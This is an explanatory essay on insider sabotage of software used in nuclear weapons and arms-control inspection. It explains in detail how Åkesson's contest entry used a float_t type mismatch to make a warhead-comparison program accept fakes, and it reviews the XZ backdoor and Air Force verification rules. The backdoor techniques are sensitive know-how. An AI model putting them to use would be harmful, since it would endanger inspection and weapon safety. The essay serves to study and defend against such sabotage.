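For the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, organizer Scott Craver and NTI set a problem in which two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each one is real. They can do this with a detector that counts gamma rays at different energies and produces a *spectrum*, a graph in which plutonium appears as peaks in characteristic places. The spectrum would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design, so the countries agree to let a computer compare it with the spectrum of a genuine warhead and show the inspectors only a yes or a no.

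Entrants wrote the function that makes this comparison. The function had to give correct answers in general but accept a fake under some unusual condition that the inspected country could arrange.

About a third of the entries used the same quirk of computer arithmetic. An undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, produces a value called "not a number," and the computer treats an ordinary comparison with that value as false. A program that rejects a warhead only if its score is below a threshold will therefore accept one whose score is not a number. The judges shortlisted few of these entries, because a careful reviewer notices an unprotected division. Philipp Klenze, a runner-up, hid the problem better by using a legitimate statistical formula that breaks down once the detector counts 1,686 rays at a single energy. A cheat could reach that count by putting an X-ray device inside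 a fake warhead.

Stephen Oman, another runner-up, wrote a program that gave a false match if the clock ran backward during the measurement. Craver reports that inspection experts told the judges they could not completely rule out such tampering because of who would have physical custody of the machines.

Linus Åkesson, from Lund in Sweden, won with a program of 66 lines. Åkesson (2016), in *Faking Fissile Material*, published it along with an explanation of the trick. On the surface, the program makes two checks. It adds up all the gamma rays to confirm that the object is radioactive enough. Then it smooths both spectra, brings out their peaks, and compares their shapes with a standard formula:

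similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the processed spectra, treated as lists of numbers. The term a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. The similarity is 1 if the peaks are in the same places and have the same relative heights. Åkesson's official documentation for the program recommended a threshold of 0.6.

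#### The mismatch of number types

Two common C types for numbers with a fractional part are the *double*, which takes up eight bytes of memory, and the *float*, which takes up four. Åkesson gave his numbers a type called "float_t," which he defined as a double in a *header*, a file of definitions that other files can include. But C's standard mathematics library also defines "float_t," and on many computers that version is a float.

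The file that prepares the spectra includes Åkesson's header, while the file that calculates the similarity includes only the library's. No file includes both, so the compiler reports no conflict. The first file passes eight-byte numbers, and the second reads them as four-byte numbers.

As a result, the code in the second file reads the right number of values but treats each as half its actual length, so it stops in the middle of the spectrum and ignores the right-hand half. It also reads every double as two floats. One is zero, because the counts are whole numbers too small to fill that part of the double, and the zeros do not affect the similarity. The other is a badly distorted version of the original number.

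The distortion comes from the exponent, the part of the stored number that sets its scale. The exponent has 11 bits in a double and 8 in a float. Reading a double as a float cuts three bits off the exponent, which amounts to dividing it by eight, so the result is roughly proportional to the eighth root of the original. A value of 10 becomes about 2.56, 100 becomes 3.39, and 1,000 becomes 4.48, so tall and short peaks end up at nearly the same height.

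Suppose a genuine warhead has two peaks in the left-hand half of its processed spectrum, with heights of 1,000 and 100. A fake has peaks in the same two places, with heights of 10 and 100. The correct similarity is 20,000 / 101,000, or about 0.20, so the program should reject the fake. With the distorted numbers, the similarity is about 0.96, and the fake passes easily.

A cheating country would leave a little plutonium in the fake to put small peaks in the correct places. It would then add another radioactive material with strong peaks in the right-hand half of the spectrum. The strong peaks satisfy the check on total radiation, and the comparison doesn't cover them. Åkesson tested the idea on 1,000 simulated fakes that contained only 10% of the reference material. Many failed, but a country needs only one that passes. One of his forged spectra passed at any threshold up to 0.72.

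#### Why it looks honest, and what would expose it

The only visible error is a missing line at the top of one file, which programmers often forget. Each file makes sense when read alone, and the comparison formula comes from a published paper on mass spectrometry. An accused programmer could plausibly claim not to have known that the library used the same name. The program smooths the spectrum by averaging 16 neighboring values. Few reviewers would question that number, but the deception depended on its being a power of two, so that the division would not disturb the zeros.

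Several routine checks would nevertheless expose the flaw:

- **A coding rule.** If every file had to include the header that declares its functions, the compiler would come across both definitions of the type and report the conflict.
- **A different computer.** On 32-bit x86 machines, the library's type is neither a float nor a double, and Åkesson's program stops working.
- **Known answers.** An examiner could give the comparison function a few short lists of numbers and check its results against a calculation by hand.
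- **A change in one place.** If an examiner adds a strong peak to the right-hand half of a test spectrum, the similarity should fall. In this program it stays the same.

An examiner can run these checks without suspecting Åkesson or understanding how the trick works, which is the main reason to make them routine. But they are easier to think of after reading his explanation, and the last two would not catch Oman's trick with the clock.

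The contest shows that such flaws are possible but not that they are common, since Craver invited people to cheat and published the best attempts. When NTI announced the result, it noted that no standards existed for writing or reviewing the code used in arms control inspections.

### Two real cases

In 1991 Michael Lauffenburger, a programmer at the defense contractor General Dynamics in San Diego, admitted planting a *logic bomb*, destructive code triggered by a set time or event. It was supposed to destroy a database of parts for the Atlas rocket, delete another set of programs and then delete itself. According to the indictment, as described in the Los Angeles Times article *Programmer Held in Alleged Sabotage Plot*, the bomb would not have affected the rocket's design or manufacture.

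Lauffenburger set the program to run and resigned. Investigators believed he hoped the company would hire him back as a well-paid consultant to repair the damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1991). Another programmer found the code by accident. A court fined Lauffenburger $5,000 and gave him three years' probation and 200 hours of community service, according to Stars and Stripes' *Man sentenced for setting up computer virus* (1992). His case shows that the usual precaution of canceling people's access when they leave doesn't stop code they planted earlier from running.

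The XZ backdoor of 2024 was far more ambitious. XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that volunteers maintain and most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, did useful work for about two years, and gained the authority to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. The malicious code was hidden in files disguised as test data, and a script in the release package inserted it when people built the software. That script was missing from the public source repository, so reviewers who read only the repository could not see how the attack worked.

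On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024 while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then, the versions of Linux that included it were mostly test versions.

The two cases call for different safeguards. Lauffenburger apparently acted out of discontent with his pay, and a background check at hiring might have found nothing. Jia Tan may have planned the attack from the beginning, and nobody had verified this person's identity. Doing so might have stopped the plot early. Comparing the release package with the reviewed source might have too, because the script was only in the package.

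### Public evidence on nuclear weapons

There seems to be no public report of an insider planting code in a fielded nuclear weapon. Anderson and colleagues collected incidents to show that subversion was a real threat, but none involved a fielded nuclear weapon. Their most dramatic example is an explosion on a Soviet gas pipeline in the 1980s, supposedly caused by control software that the United States had sabotaged and allowed Soviet agents to obtain. The story rests on a 2004 account by the columnist William Safire, and others have since doubted that the explosion happened. According to the same paper, the Soviet Union came to distrust all the technology it had stolen, and scientists stopped or delayed their work, which would mean that suspicion alone can cause some of the disruption a saboteur wants.

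The lack of public cases of planted code in nuclear weapons is only weak evidence that none exist. A government that found such code would have strong reasons to keep the discovery secret. Several of the publicly known backdoors in other software were also found by accident, through an odd error code, a colleague who saw the program, or a half-second delay. Without such an accident, a backdoor in a weapon could go unnoticed until the weapon was retired, particularly if the trigger was a wartime message that nobody ever sent.

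## 1970s to 1990s: the growth of independent software verification

At about the time Karger and Schell were attacking Multics, the Air Force paid for a detailed study of how a contractor wrote and tested missile software. In *Software Validation Study*, Brosius (1973) used engineers' files and interviews to reconstruct the development of the programs for Minuteman III, the third version of the missile. He worked for Autonetics, which wrote the software and built the missile's guidance system, so his criticisms are more convincing than his praise.

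### Minuteman III software in 1973

Each missile carried a computer with a rotating disk memory that held 14,137 words. A ground program, used in the silo, and a flight program each took up about half. Autonetics wrote them in machine language, one processor instruction at a time, and had to arrange the instructions to suit the disk's rotation. This left little room for separate modules, so code for different functions was interwoven and hard to read separately. The software also had to work with equipment or programs from four other contractors.

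Scarce memory gave some accidental protection. Engineers were deleting features to make everything fit, so a saboteur had few spare words of memory for a new function. But a saboteur could still change an existing instruction, which takes no extra memory.

Testing had three stages. Programmers first tried out their own code, usually without recording what they tested, and decided for themselves when they had done enough. Testers then verified the program. For the ground program, they eventually did this by checking the program against a written list of requirements. Finally, Autonetics demonstrated the program to quality inspectors and the customer. The standard demonstration of the ground program lasted at most 16 hours and largely repeated earlier tests.

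Brosius called the program testing "relatively unstructured, undisciplined" and only marginally adequate. Testers repeated the same tests of the missile's main functions many times, but nobody could be sure that the tests had run every *branch*, a path the program takes only under certain conditions. Two errors survived considerable testing, and he believed that only examining the program's structure could reasonably have found them.

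Such a process would probably have revealed an addition that upset the missile's alignment, messages or accuracy in simulated flight. It could easily have missed a backdoor in a branch of the code that no test ran. Autonetics verified the operational flight program mainly by simulating five missions, and a function that stayed idle in all five would have passed. Testers could miss even visible errors. After the first test flight, engineers found several mistakes in the flight program that a careful reader would have noticed in the printouts from earlier simulations.

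Another weakness of the list of requirements for the ground program was that Autonetics wrote it after the program. An engineer who consulted the code while writing the list might have mistaken a planted branch for a requirement. If the list left the branch out, the testers would have had no reason to try it.

The contractors did consider deliberate acts in a separate *launch actions study*. Each contractor looked for anything one person could do to its products to cause or contribute to an unauthorized launch. Software was an obvious candidate because it partly controlled the equipment in the silo. The study for Minuteman II, the previous version, led to one minor change in the ground program, and the study for Minuteman III led to none. Because each contractor examined its own work, a programmer who had planted malicious code might have helped write the study.

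### From launch security to general verification

An outside organization began checking Autonetics' software on Minuteman II, whose development started in 1962. The check was very limited at first, and was meant for flight safety and as extra protection against an unauthorized or accidental launch. On Minuteman III it became established practice and covered other aspects of the program too. The broader check on Minuteman therefore seems to have grown out of the concern about launches rather than ordinary quality control.

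The general practice became known as *independent verification and validation* (IV&V). Verification means confirming that software matches its specification, and validation means confirming that the system meets its users' goals. Neither check confirms that the software does nothing else. By 1992 industry had used IV&V for more than 20 years.

The U.S. Air Force's nuclear version is NSCCA, the cross-check analysis introduced earlier. The Air Force manual *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) replaced a regulation of May 1990. Under the manual, software that could control a critical function, process its data or report its status "may undergo" NSCCA, which left the choice to whoever planned the certification.

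Designers had to protect critical functions against accidental and deliberate unauthorized operation. Several of the 1994 rules also made code easier to examine than the Minuteman programs had been. Programmers had to use an approved higher-level language wherever possible, give each critical routine a single entry and a single exit, and limit it to one critical command. Evaluators had to perform a *critical data element analysis*, which listed every routine that could change or check the data on which a critical function depended, and the order in which this happened. For example, a launch routine might run only when three values in memory are correct. If the analysis showed that a maintenance routine also set one of those values, evaluators could investigate it as a possible mistake or sabotage.

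The 1994 criteria for evaluating software do not include an explicit search for malicious code. The U.S. Air Force standard *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)* comes closer. It defines NSCCA as work by an organization that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The analysts must confirm that the program performs its critical functions correctly and has no unintended functions that could violate nuclear safety. But this revision refers to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which the Air Force created in 2006, so its wording is not evidence of the rules in the 1990s.

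These documents don't show when a search for malicious code was first explicitly required. Checks with that purpose go back to the 1960s, when outsiders examined the Minuteman II software partly to prevent an unauthorized launch. The Air Force's 2020 criteria explicitly mention deliberate sabotage. Earlier regulations may have too, particularly the separate instruction that governed nuclear certification in 1994.

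### Three kinds of independence

A committee that reviewed the software of NASA's Space Shuttle explained the three kinds of independence in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*:

- **Technical independence:** the examiners took no part in developing the software, reach their own understanding of it and use their own tools where practical. Without it, they may adopt the developers' assumptions, or accept a saboteur's plausible explanation of an odd piece of code. A shared compiler or simulator can also hide errors, so the examiners should test it separately.
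- **Managerial independence:** the examiners belong to an organization outside both the developer and the office that runs the program. They choose what to examine and how, and ideally report to the developers and the managers at the same time. Without it, a manager can steer them away from part of the code or sit on a finding.
- **Financial independence:** someone outside the developer and the program office controls the examiners' budget. Without it, either one can end an awkward examination by moving the money elsewhere.

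Autonetics had earlier set up its own verification unit that was weak in all three. The staff were inexperienced and relied heavily on the programmers whose work they were checking. The company disbanded the unit in 1970, when work and funding declined. System engineers later took over planning and judging ground-program tests. This was an improvement, but they still belonged to the software organization, consulted the programmers and used the same test equipment.

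The Navy's arrangement for the Trident submarine program was much stricter: one naval laboratory developed the software, and a separate one verified it.

Air Force officials told the Shuttle committee that the farther independent examiners are from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings take to arrive. This delay is a drawback for ordinary mistakes, which cost less to fix early. It matters less for sabotage, provided the findings arrive before anyone installs the software. A saboteur also learns less about the tests when the examiners keep their distance.

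### The dispute over the Space Shuttle

After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a review committee found that IBM, which wrote the Shuttle's main flight software of about 500,000 lines, was also doing the supposedly independent verification. In May 1988 NASA gave the verification work to another company, Intermetrics. By 1992 the Shuttle program office wanted to end Intermetrics' contract because it considered the software and its development process mature and thought it could make better use of the $3.2 million a year.

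A committee led by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, disagreed in the National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992). The outside examiners had written or prompted 37 error reports since 1988. Twelve of these concerned errors in the most severe category, which could have destroyed a shuttle or killed its crew. The developers' own checks had missed those errors.

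Four of the 12 involved the interaction between IBM's software and a backup program by Rockwell. One could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have caused the loss of the shuttle and crew if the astronauts had needed the backup while aborting an ascent. Each developer had reason to concentrate on its own product, so errors in how the two programs interacted were easy to miss. The Minuteman software, with its five contractors, had the same problem, and a saboteur might target such a gap.

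The program office said it would keep a strong outside check if money were no issue, so the argument was about whether the reduction in risk justified the cost. The committee pointed out that the flight software cost well over $100 million a year, which makes the outside check about 3% of the total, and that replacing Challenger had cost about $2 billion. NASA's safety office in Houston offered to take over some of the work. Its staff would have checked whether the developers followed their procedures, but not the software itself, so they could have missed a function planted by a developer who followed every procedure.

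The committee recommended keeping the contract. Its evidence was strong but incomplete, since nobody could say how many of the 12 errors would have been found another way before causing harm. Although the examiners were technically separate from IBM, they were vulnerable because the program office that wanted to save money also controlled their funding.

Outside examination had limits too. In May 1992, during the shuttle Endeavour's first mission, a routine for meeting a satellite failed because it mixed numbers of two different precisions. The crew succeeded only after controllers sent a suitable value from the ground. Intermetrics concentrated on ascent and descent, so a routine for use in orbit was outside its main area. The error was accidental, but Linus Åkesson later planted a closely related one in his warhead-inspection program.

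### Do separate teams have separate blind spots?

Leveson had already studied whether separate teams make different mistakes. In 1986, she and John Knight of the University of Virginia published an experiment on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program independently, all the versions run together, and a majority vote decides the output. The method should improve reliability most if the versions fail independently, so that their failure rates can be multiplied.

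The test program was suitably close to missile work. It took radar points and a set of parameters, evaluated 15 conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, describe the design, which they later repeated:

1. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version in Pascal from the same specification, without communicating with one another.
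2. A version entered the experiment only if it passed 200 random tests.
3. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A single wrong bit among the 241 bits of output counted as a failure.

The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from a few difficult geometric calculations.

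A theory by Eckhardt and Lee explains why separation is not enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. For two versions written separately, and an input chosen at random,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over all inputs, and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The formula reduces to the usual multiplication only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose the programmers never speak to each other, and half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, while none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.5%, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

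Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had made inaccurate statements about it. They also said it was meant only to test whether versions fail independently, which is a different question from whether several versions are better than one.

Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, wanted developers to impose differences on the teams as well as keep them apart. The 1986 programmers worked separately, but they all used the same language and many presumably had similar training. More deliberate variety might have made their errors less alike.

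Ron and colleagues tested a more varied set of programs, written by AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems with various models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected, and programs written in different languages and by different agent systems shared errors. The models may have learned from much of the same text, so this is not a perfect test of what Avizienis proposed. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification that all the programs shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly attributes the 1986 result to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning.

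Using several versions was still much more reliable than using one. In the 2026 experiment, single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on an average of 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

Both experiments studied people or machines writing programs, not examiners looking for sabotage, so they don't give a failure rate for verifiers. But outside examiners should likewise add little if they have trouble with the same code as the developer's own reviewers. A saboteur who knows which code people find hard to read will put the planted function there. A second team therefore adds the most when it works differently, such as by tracing signals through the code while the first team runs tests.

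Separate versions can protect against a single insider, though the experiments did not measure this. A programmer on one team cannot plant anything in another team's version, so a majority vote among three would normally overrule the sabotaged one. However, an insider who helps write the specification could introduce a weakness that all the teams would build in, and examiners who took their requirements from that document would have no reason to object.

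## 2020 to 2022: how the Air Force separates developers, verifiers and certifiers

For its most sensitive software, the Air Force guards against this by having the examiners write their own requirements and tests. The procedure is in the software manual it issued in March 2020 and revised in August 2022. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) reports that the Air Force planned to publish a replacement in April 2025. Specialists were still rewriting the manual that June, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), and in July 2026 the service's publications site still carried the 2022 text.

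### Four roles

In the manual, the Department of the Air Force divides the work among four bodies:

- The *program office* manages the weapon system. It chooses the developer and the verification organization, and bears ultimate responsibility for meeting the manual's requirements.
- The *development organization* writes the software and documents how it complies.
- The *verification organization* examines the software and must keep itself independent of the developer.
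- The *Air Force Safety Center*, through its nuclear weapons safety branch, decides which requirements apply and how strict the verification must be. It approves the choice of verifier and the verification plan, and it certifies the software.

The verifiers cannot reject software themselves. They report defects, and the Safety Center or someone it delegates decides how much each one affects safety.

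The Safety Center and the program office answer to different superiors. Under a U.S. Air Force policy directive, assistant secretaries for acquisition oversee weapons purchases, while the chief of safety oversees nuclear surety. A program manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot order the certifier to sign.

The verification organization has less protection. It must be independent of the developer, but the manual does not require the same independence from the program office that selects it. The outside examiners of the Space Shuttle's software nearly lost their contract because the program office controlled their funding. The Safety Center can reject a verifier, which partly offsets this weakness but does not protect against a budget cut halfway through the work.

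These rules also don't cover every program on the path to a weapon. The Air Force accepts software that the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy produced and qualified for their own equipment, provided it runs in the same environment.

### Three levels of verification

The Safety Center can order NSCCA or one of two less demanding examinations. A *Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation* (NSATE) is also independent but does not look for sabotage. *Nuclear Safety Regression Testing* is a selective retest after a change to a system the Air Force has certified.

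| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the software do what it should, and nothing else? | Does it meet the nuclear safety requirements? | Has a change disturbed any Critical Signals? |
| Examiner | Independent organization | Independent organization | Usually the developer |
| View of defects | Possibly deliberate | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Tests | Examiners write their own | Examiners may use the developer's | The developer's |
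| Laboratory | Shared only with justification and government-approved oversight, never at the same time | May be shared, but never at the same time | Shared |
| Security of the examination | Special measures against sabotage | Industry standard | Industry standard |

A component should undergo NSCCA if it initiates, affects or validates a Critical Signal, or if it shares unpartitioned memory with a component that affects one. Software that protects the weapon system without human involvement should also undergo NSCCA, unless another agency has already certified it.

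NSATE is for software less directly connected to the weapon. It covers programs that move targeting data within an aircraft or missile, custom software that relays Critical Signals, and equipment that tests critical components before installation. Some of this software would be attractive to a saboteur, because test equipment that wrongly passes a damaged part could leave a crew unable to make a weapon safe. Yet NSATE examiners assume that any defects are honest mistakes.

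A navigation device normally needs an NSATE too, but it may not if the weapon system combines it with a second device that works on a different physical principle, such as radar alongside inertial sensors. The program that combines the two would then most likely need an NSCCA, because it affects how the target's location is confirmed.

A saboteur would gain most by getting a change into the regression-testing category, where developers usually run their own tests. The Safety Center decides which category a change belongs in, but it relies on the program office's analysis of where Critical Signals flow. An insider could also spread sabotage over several minor-looking changes. The Safety Center can order a retest when changes might together affect Critical Signals, even across several releases, but the retest would still use the developer's tests.

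### An NSCCA, step by step

The Department of the Air Force doesn't prescribe a single sequence, but the work falls into roughly this order:

1. **Requirements.** The verifiers start with the certification requirements plan for the weapon system. They derive high-level safety objectives from it, and then detailed requirements that they can check. Every requirement must trace back to an objective, and every objective to the plan. The Safety Center approves their verification plan before they carry it out.
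2. **Tests for sabotage.** The verifiers develop their own procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions. The program office may show them the developer's equivalent procedures only after they have done so.
3. **Tools.** The developer hands over only what the verifiers need to duplicate its working environment. They get everything else from the original supplier, such as the company that makes the tool.
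4. **Source code.** The verifiers examine all the source code, including code that another program generated. They may use design documents but cannot rely on them alone. If the software is a new version of a certified program, they must also analyze every component that connects to it.
5. **Execution.** They run the production software on hardware equivalent to the real equipment, or on a simulation that they can show is equivalent. The data must represent real operations, including the conditions a weapon may meet between storage and its target. They should also rebuild the software and compare it with the delivered file.
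6. **Report.** For each procedure, the verifiers record an identifier, the name of the person who carried it out, and the result. They send the report directly to the Safety Center, and the program office's own submission includes a summary.

The first step only partly solves the problem of a shared specification. The program manager prepares the requirements plan, so a gap in it could mislead both the developer and the verifiers. Officials from the Safety Center and the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center also have to sign the plan, which gives them a chance to notice the gap.

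The Air Force considers analysis and inspection generally suitable for showing compliance, but it expects running the software to reveal more anomalies, particularly in complex systems. That expectation is reasonable for ordinary faults, but verifiers depend mainly on reading the code to find a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Barriers between verifiers and developers

The developer and the verification organization cannot belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, they cannot share a manager below the commander of a major command (one of the Air Force's largest divisions) or the director of an agency. No lower-level manager can therefore tell one group to write the code and the other to approve it.

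Verifiers might still go easy on a developer in the hope of a job. The developer therefore may not employ a former verifier on the same program until at least three years after that person last worked for the verification organization, or the length of the most recent release cycle, whichever is longer. That cycle is the time between the last two official releases.

The waiting period has two gaps. The contractor may hire the verifier immediately for another program, where a large company can reward someone just as well. And a programmer who moves the other way, from the developer to the verification team, faces no fixed wait, although the Safety Center could object that the team was no longer technically independent.

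Everyone on the verification team signs a nondisclosure agreement covering its requirements, procedures, processes and methods. Even a defect report should not let the developer work out which test found the defect. If verifiers discover that a prearm signal gets through after an unusual series of cockpit entries, they can describe the faulty behavior without revealing what led them to try that series. This secrecy makes faults harder for honest programmers to repair, because they can't rerun the test.

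### Reporting suspected sabotage

Verifiers normally send defect reports to the program office and may also send them to the Safety Center. The developer then corrects or mitigates any defect that affects safety. But if a defect appears to be sabotage, the Department of the Air Force requires verifiers to report it directly to the Safety Center.

The manual does not give a reason, but the ordinary route could warn the saboteur, who would then have time to destroy evidence or prepare an innocent explanation. The program office may prefer to treat the defect as a mistake, because an investigation would delay the weapon. The saboteur might also have an accomplice there.

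The direct route works only if the verifiers suspect sabotage. They would probably treat a flaw like those in the Underhanded C Contest as an ordinary defect and send it back to the developer, who would repair the code while the saboteur kept their job. The manual also advises verifiers to give all defect reports to the program office and makes no clear exception for suspected sabotage, so a direct report may not stay confidential.

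A saboteur who cannot fool the verifiers might tamper with their work instead, for example by altering a tool so that it skips a file or by changing a recorded failure to a pass. A corrupted examination could be worse than none, because it would give the Safety Center false confidence. NSCCA teams must therefore keep source code, tools and procedures in a system that records who made each change and prevents that person from later denying it. They audit this system to confirm that they examined the recorded version of the software and used only reviewed tools. The program office should give the Safety Center a review of the team's activities, including its protection against sabotage, at least once a year.

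### An invented change to a prearming component

Suppose an aircraft's crew prearms its bombs through a small software component, and the program office wants this component to work with a new cockpit display. A programmer at the developer uses the update to plant a backdoor. When a particular maintenance message arrives, the component acts as if the crew had consented.

The program office first describes the change and traces the Critical Signals it could affect. Because the component initiates a prearm signal, the Safety Center orders an NSCCA. If the program office had wrongly described the update as changing only the display, the Safety Center might have ordered only regression testing, and the developer would have tested its own sabotaged code.

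The programmer's colleagues have the first chance to notice the backdoor, but they may accept a plausible explanation, for example that technicians need the message to check the wiring. The verifiers have less reason to trust the programmer's explanation. The manual allows software to assemble the prearm signal only as a result of operator action. A verifier who traces every route to the code that assembles the signal should find one that starts with a maintenance message instead. The verifiers would also examine the component that sends the message, since it connects to the changed component.

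If the verifiers recognize the route as possible sabotage, they report it directly to the Safety Center. If they miss it, their report is clean, and the Safety Center will probably certify the software.

For the backdoor to get through, the programmer's colleagues and the verifiers must both overlook it, or someone in one of those groups must help. The Safety Center is a weaker obstacle because it mainly judges plans and results. The Nuclear Weapons Center gives it technical analysis, but the manual doesn't require either body to repeat the verifiers' reading of the code. Only two of the four organizations routinely examine the code, and one of those employs the saboteur. The two groups could also miss the backdoor for the same reason, since Knight and Leveson found that separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult problems.

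### The dispute over the F-35A

The independence rules were hard to follow when the Air Force prepared the F-35A fighter to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb. The government had no F-35A laboratory of its own for the verification, because the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, owned the test facilities and software.

According to the verification team's June 2021 report, which the Department of Defense Inspector General quotes, Lockheed Martin guided the team to the relevant code. The company was reluctant to give full access to its source code and laboratories, so it supplied only the code for the aircraft's nuclear role. Its own engineers configured and operated the laboratory during the tests.

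There is no public sign that anyone misused this arrangement, but a saboteur at the company could have. They could have left out the file they had tampered with when helping to choose the files, or used their role operating the laboratory to see which tests the verifiers ran, despite the secrecy rules.

The head of the Safety Center's weapons safety division objected in an October 2021 memorandum with "Violation of Independence" in its subject line. The F-35 program office and the Safety Center agreed that December on how to resolve the objections, and the Safety Center issued its certification in July 2022.

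The inspector general later concluded that the team had remained independent, based on interviews, the verification report and the team's signed statement. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who by then headed the weapons safety division, rejected this conclusion in March 2024, writing that the team had not maintained its independence and that the Safety Center had needed to intervene. The inspector general's office replied that the Safety Center had not documented a violation of any Air Force instruction or manual, and that the office's own evaluation had not covered the specifics of the verification.

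Lazar seems right about what happened, since the team acknowledged that it had to rely on the manufacturer. It is harder to decide whether this broke a rule. The inspector general found that the 2020 manual required technical, managerial and financial independence without defining them, and did not address whether verifiers could use a contractor's laboratory, staff and software. The 2022 text requires verifiers to explain how they compensate for sharing a laboratory, but does not specify which measures to use. The Air Force agreed to settle these points in the delayed rewrite.

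### Collusion, waivers and the unknown detection rate

The barriers make it harder for a developer to recruit a verifier, but they offer little protection if the two already know each other or if a foreign intelligence service has recruited them separately. The Department of the Air Force does not require two verifiers to examine the same code in an NSCCA, so a developer might need only one corrupt verifier with the right assignment. Recording a name beside each result may deter some people and would help investigators afterward.

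A team with enough qualified people could avoid this by having two verifiers check sensitive code separately. The F-35A team needed help finding the relevant code, which suggests that such expertise can be scarce outside the developer. The waiting period may make recruitment harder still, because specialists who become verifiers cannot develop the same software for a time.

Waivers are another way around the rules. A program office that cannot meet a requirement should obtain a *deviation*, through a process covered in the U.S. Air Force's main instruction on nuclear surety. The Department of Defense Inspector General reports that the Safety Center's weapons safety division, which is responsible for the criteria, must approve any departure from them. This keeps the decision away from program managers, but it also means that one division writes the rules, grants exceptions to them and issues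 the certification.

Someone who misled or corrupted that division could defeat several safeguards at once. A group that includes representatives of the Department of Energy and several military commands provides some outside scrutiny by also studying the safety of each weapon system, but an appointee from the same division chairs it. The division also faces pressure about schedules. At the 2025 rewrite conference, Segura reports, Lazar promised to help weapon programs meet the standards "without slowing you down."

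The largest uncertainty is how often an NSCCA would find a planted function. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, nobody can check every line of nuclear software or every combination of states it could produce. But reviewers can read every line of a small component, and the Air Force requires the lowest-level software that initiates or relays a Critical Signal to have only that purpose, which should keep it short enough. They still could not check every combination of states, even for a short program.

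The Air Force has published no detection rate for NSCCA. It could estimate one by planting flaws in copies of real programs and asking verifiers to check the copies without telling them which were altered, much as Karger and Schell tested Multics. If verifiers found 20 out of 20 planted flaws, their miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to find about 300 without missing any, and the flaws would have to be as well disguised as a real saboteur's.

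## How the Air Force controls code, tools and releases

An independent examination does little good if the verifiers cannot understand the code, or if the weapon later runs different code. The Air Force's software manual therefore also restricts how developers write code, where they get their tools, and how the finished program reaches the weapon.

### Records of changes

The Department of the Air Force requires developers, like NSCCA teams, to keep source code, finished software and test procedures in a system that prevents people from later denying their changes. The manual does not prescribe a method, but digital signatures are a common one. The system computes a *hash*, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file changes. The programmer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If each entry also contains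 the hash of the previous one, nobody can remove or backdate a change without being detected.

The Air Force team that attacked Multics impersonated a staff member and reset the dates on the altered files. With signed records, they would have needed a programmer's secret key as well. A saboteur on the project already has a key, so the record would show who submitted the malicious line but not that it was malicious. The record may still deter people, and investigators can use it to find everything else that person changed.

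Developers must also put every change through the same complete testing as the original code. This makes it harder for a saboteur to wait until testing is over and then add malicious code disguised as a minor repair.

### Code from outside

Developers may use open-source or commercial software only if its source code is available and they have fully reviewed it to the level that certification requires. The rule protects against outsiders such as Jia Tan, who planted the XZ backdoor. But part of that backdoor was only in the release package, so reviewers have to read the files they will build from.

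The verifiers may accept the developer's review documents as proof, so an insider who did the review could vouch for a package containing an accomplice's backdoor.

The Department of the Air Force also doesn't require developers to analyze the source code of a *real-time operating system* if it meets other requirements. These systems run other programs on a strict schedule. For example, the system must have been on the market for at least five years, with regular repairs and few changes to its scheduler. It must also keep programs apart in memory, and developers must disable every option the weapon doesn't need.

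Five years of commercial use is good evidence that software is free of common accidental faults, but much weaker evidence that nobody has sabotaged it. A backdoor with a rare trigger would cause other customers no trouble, and XZ Utils was already a mature product when Jia Tan joined the project and later added a backdoor. The exception is serious because a backdoor in the operating system could undo the separation between all the other programs.

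### Buying a compiler

The Air Force doesn't certify compilers, but it expects developers to use mature ones from reputable suppliers. The Safety Center may rule out a tool or supplier based on threat information. Developers must acquire compilers through "blind buys," or in some other way that keeps the toolmaker from learning that the customer builds nuclear weapon systems.

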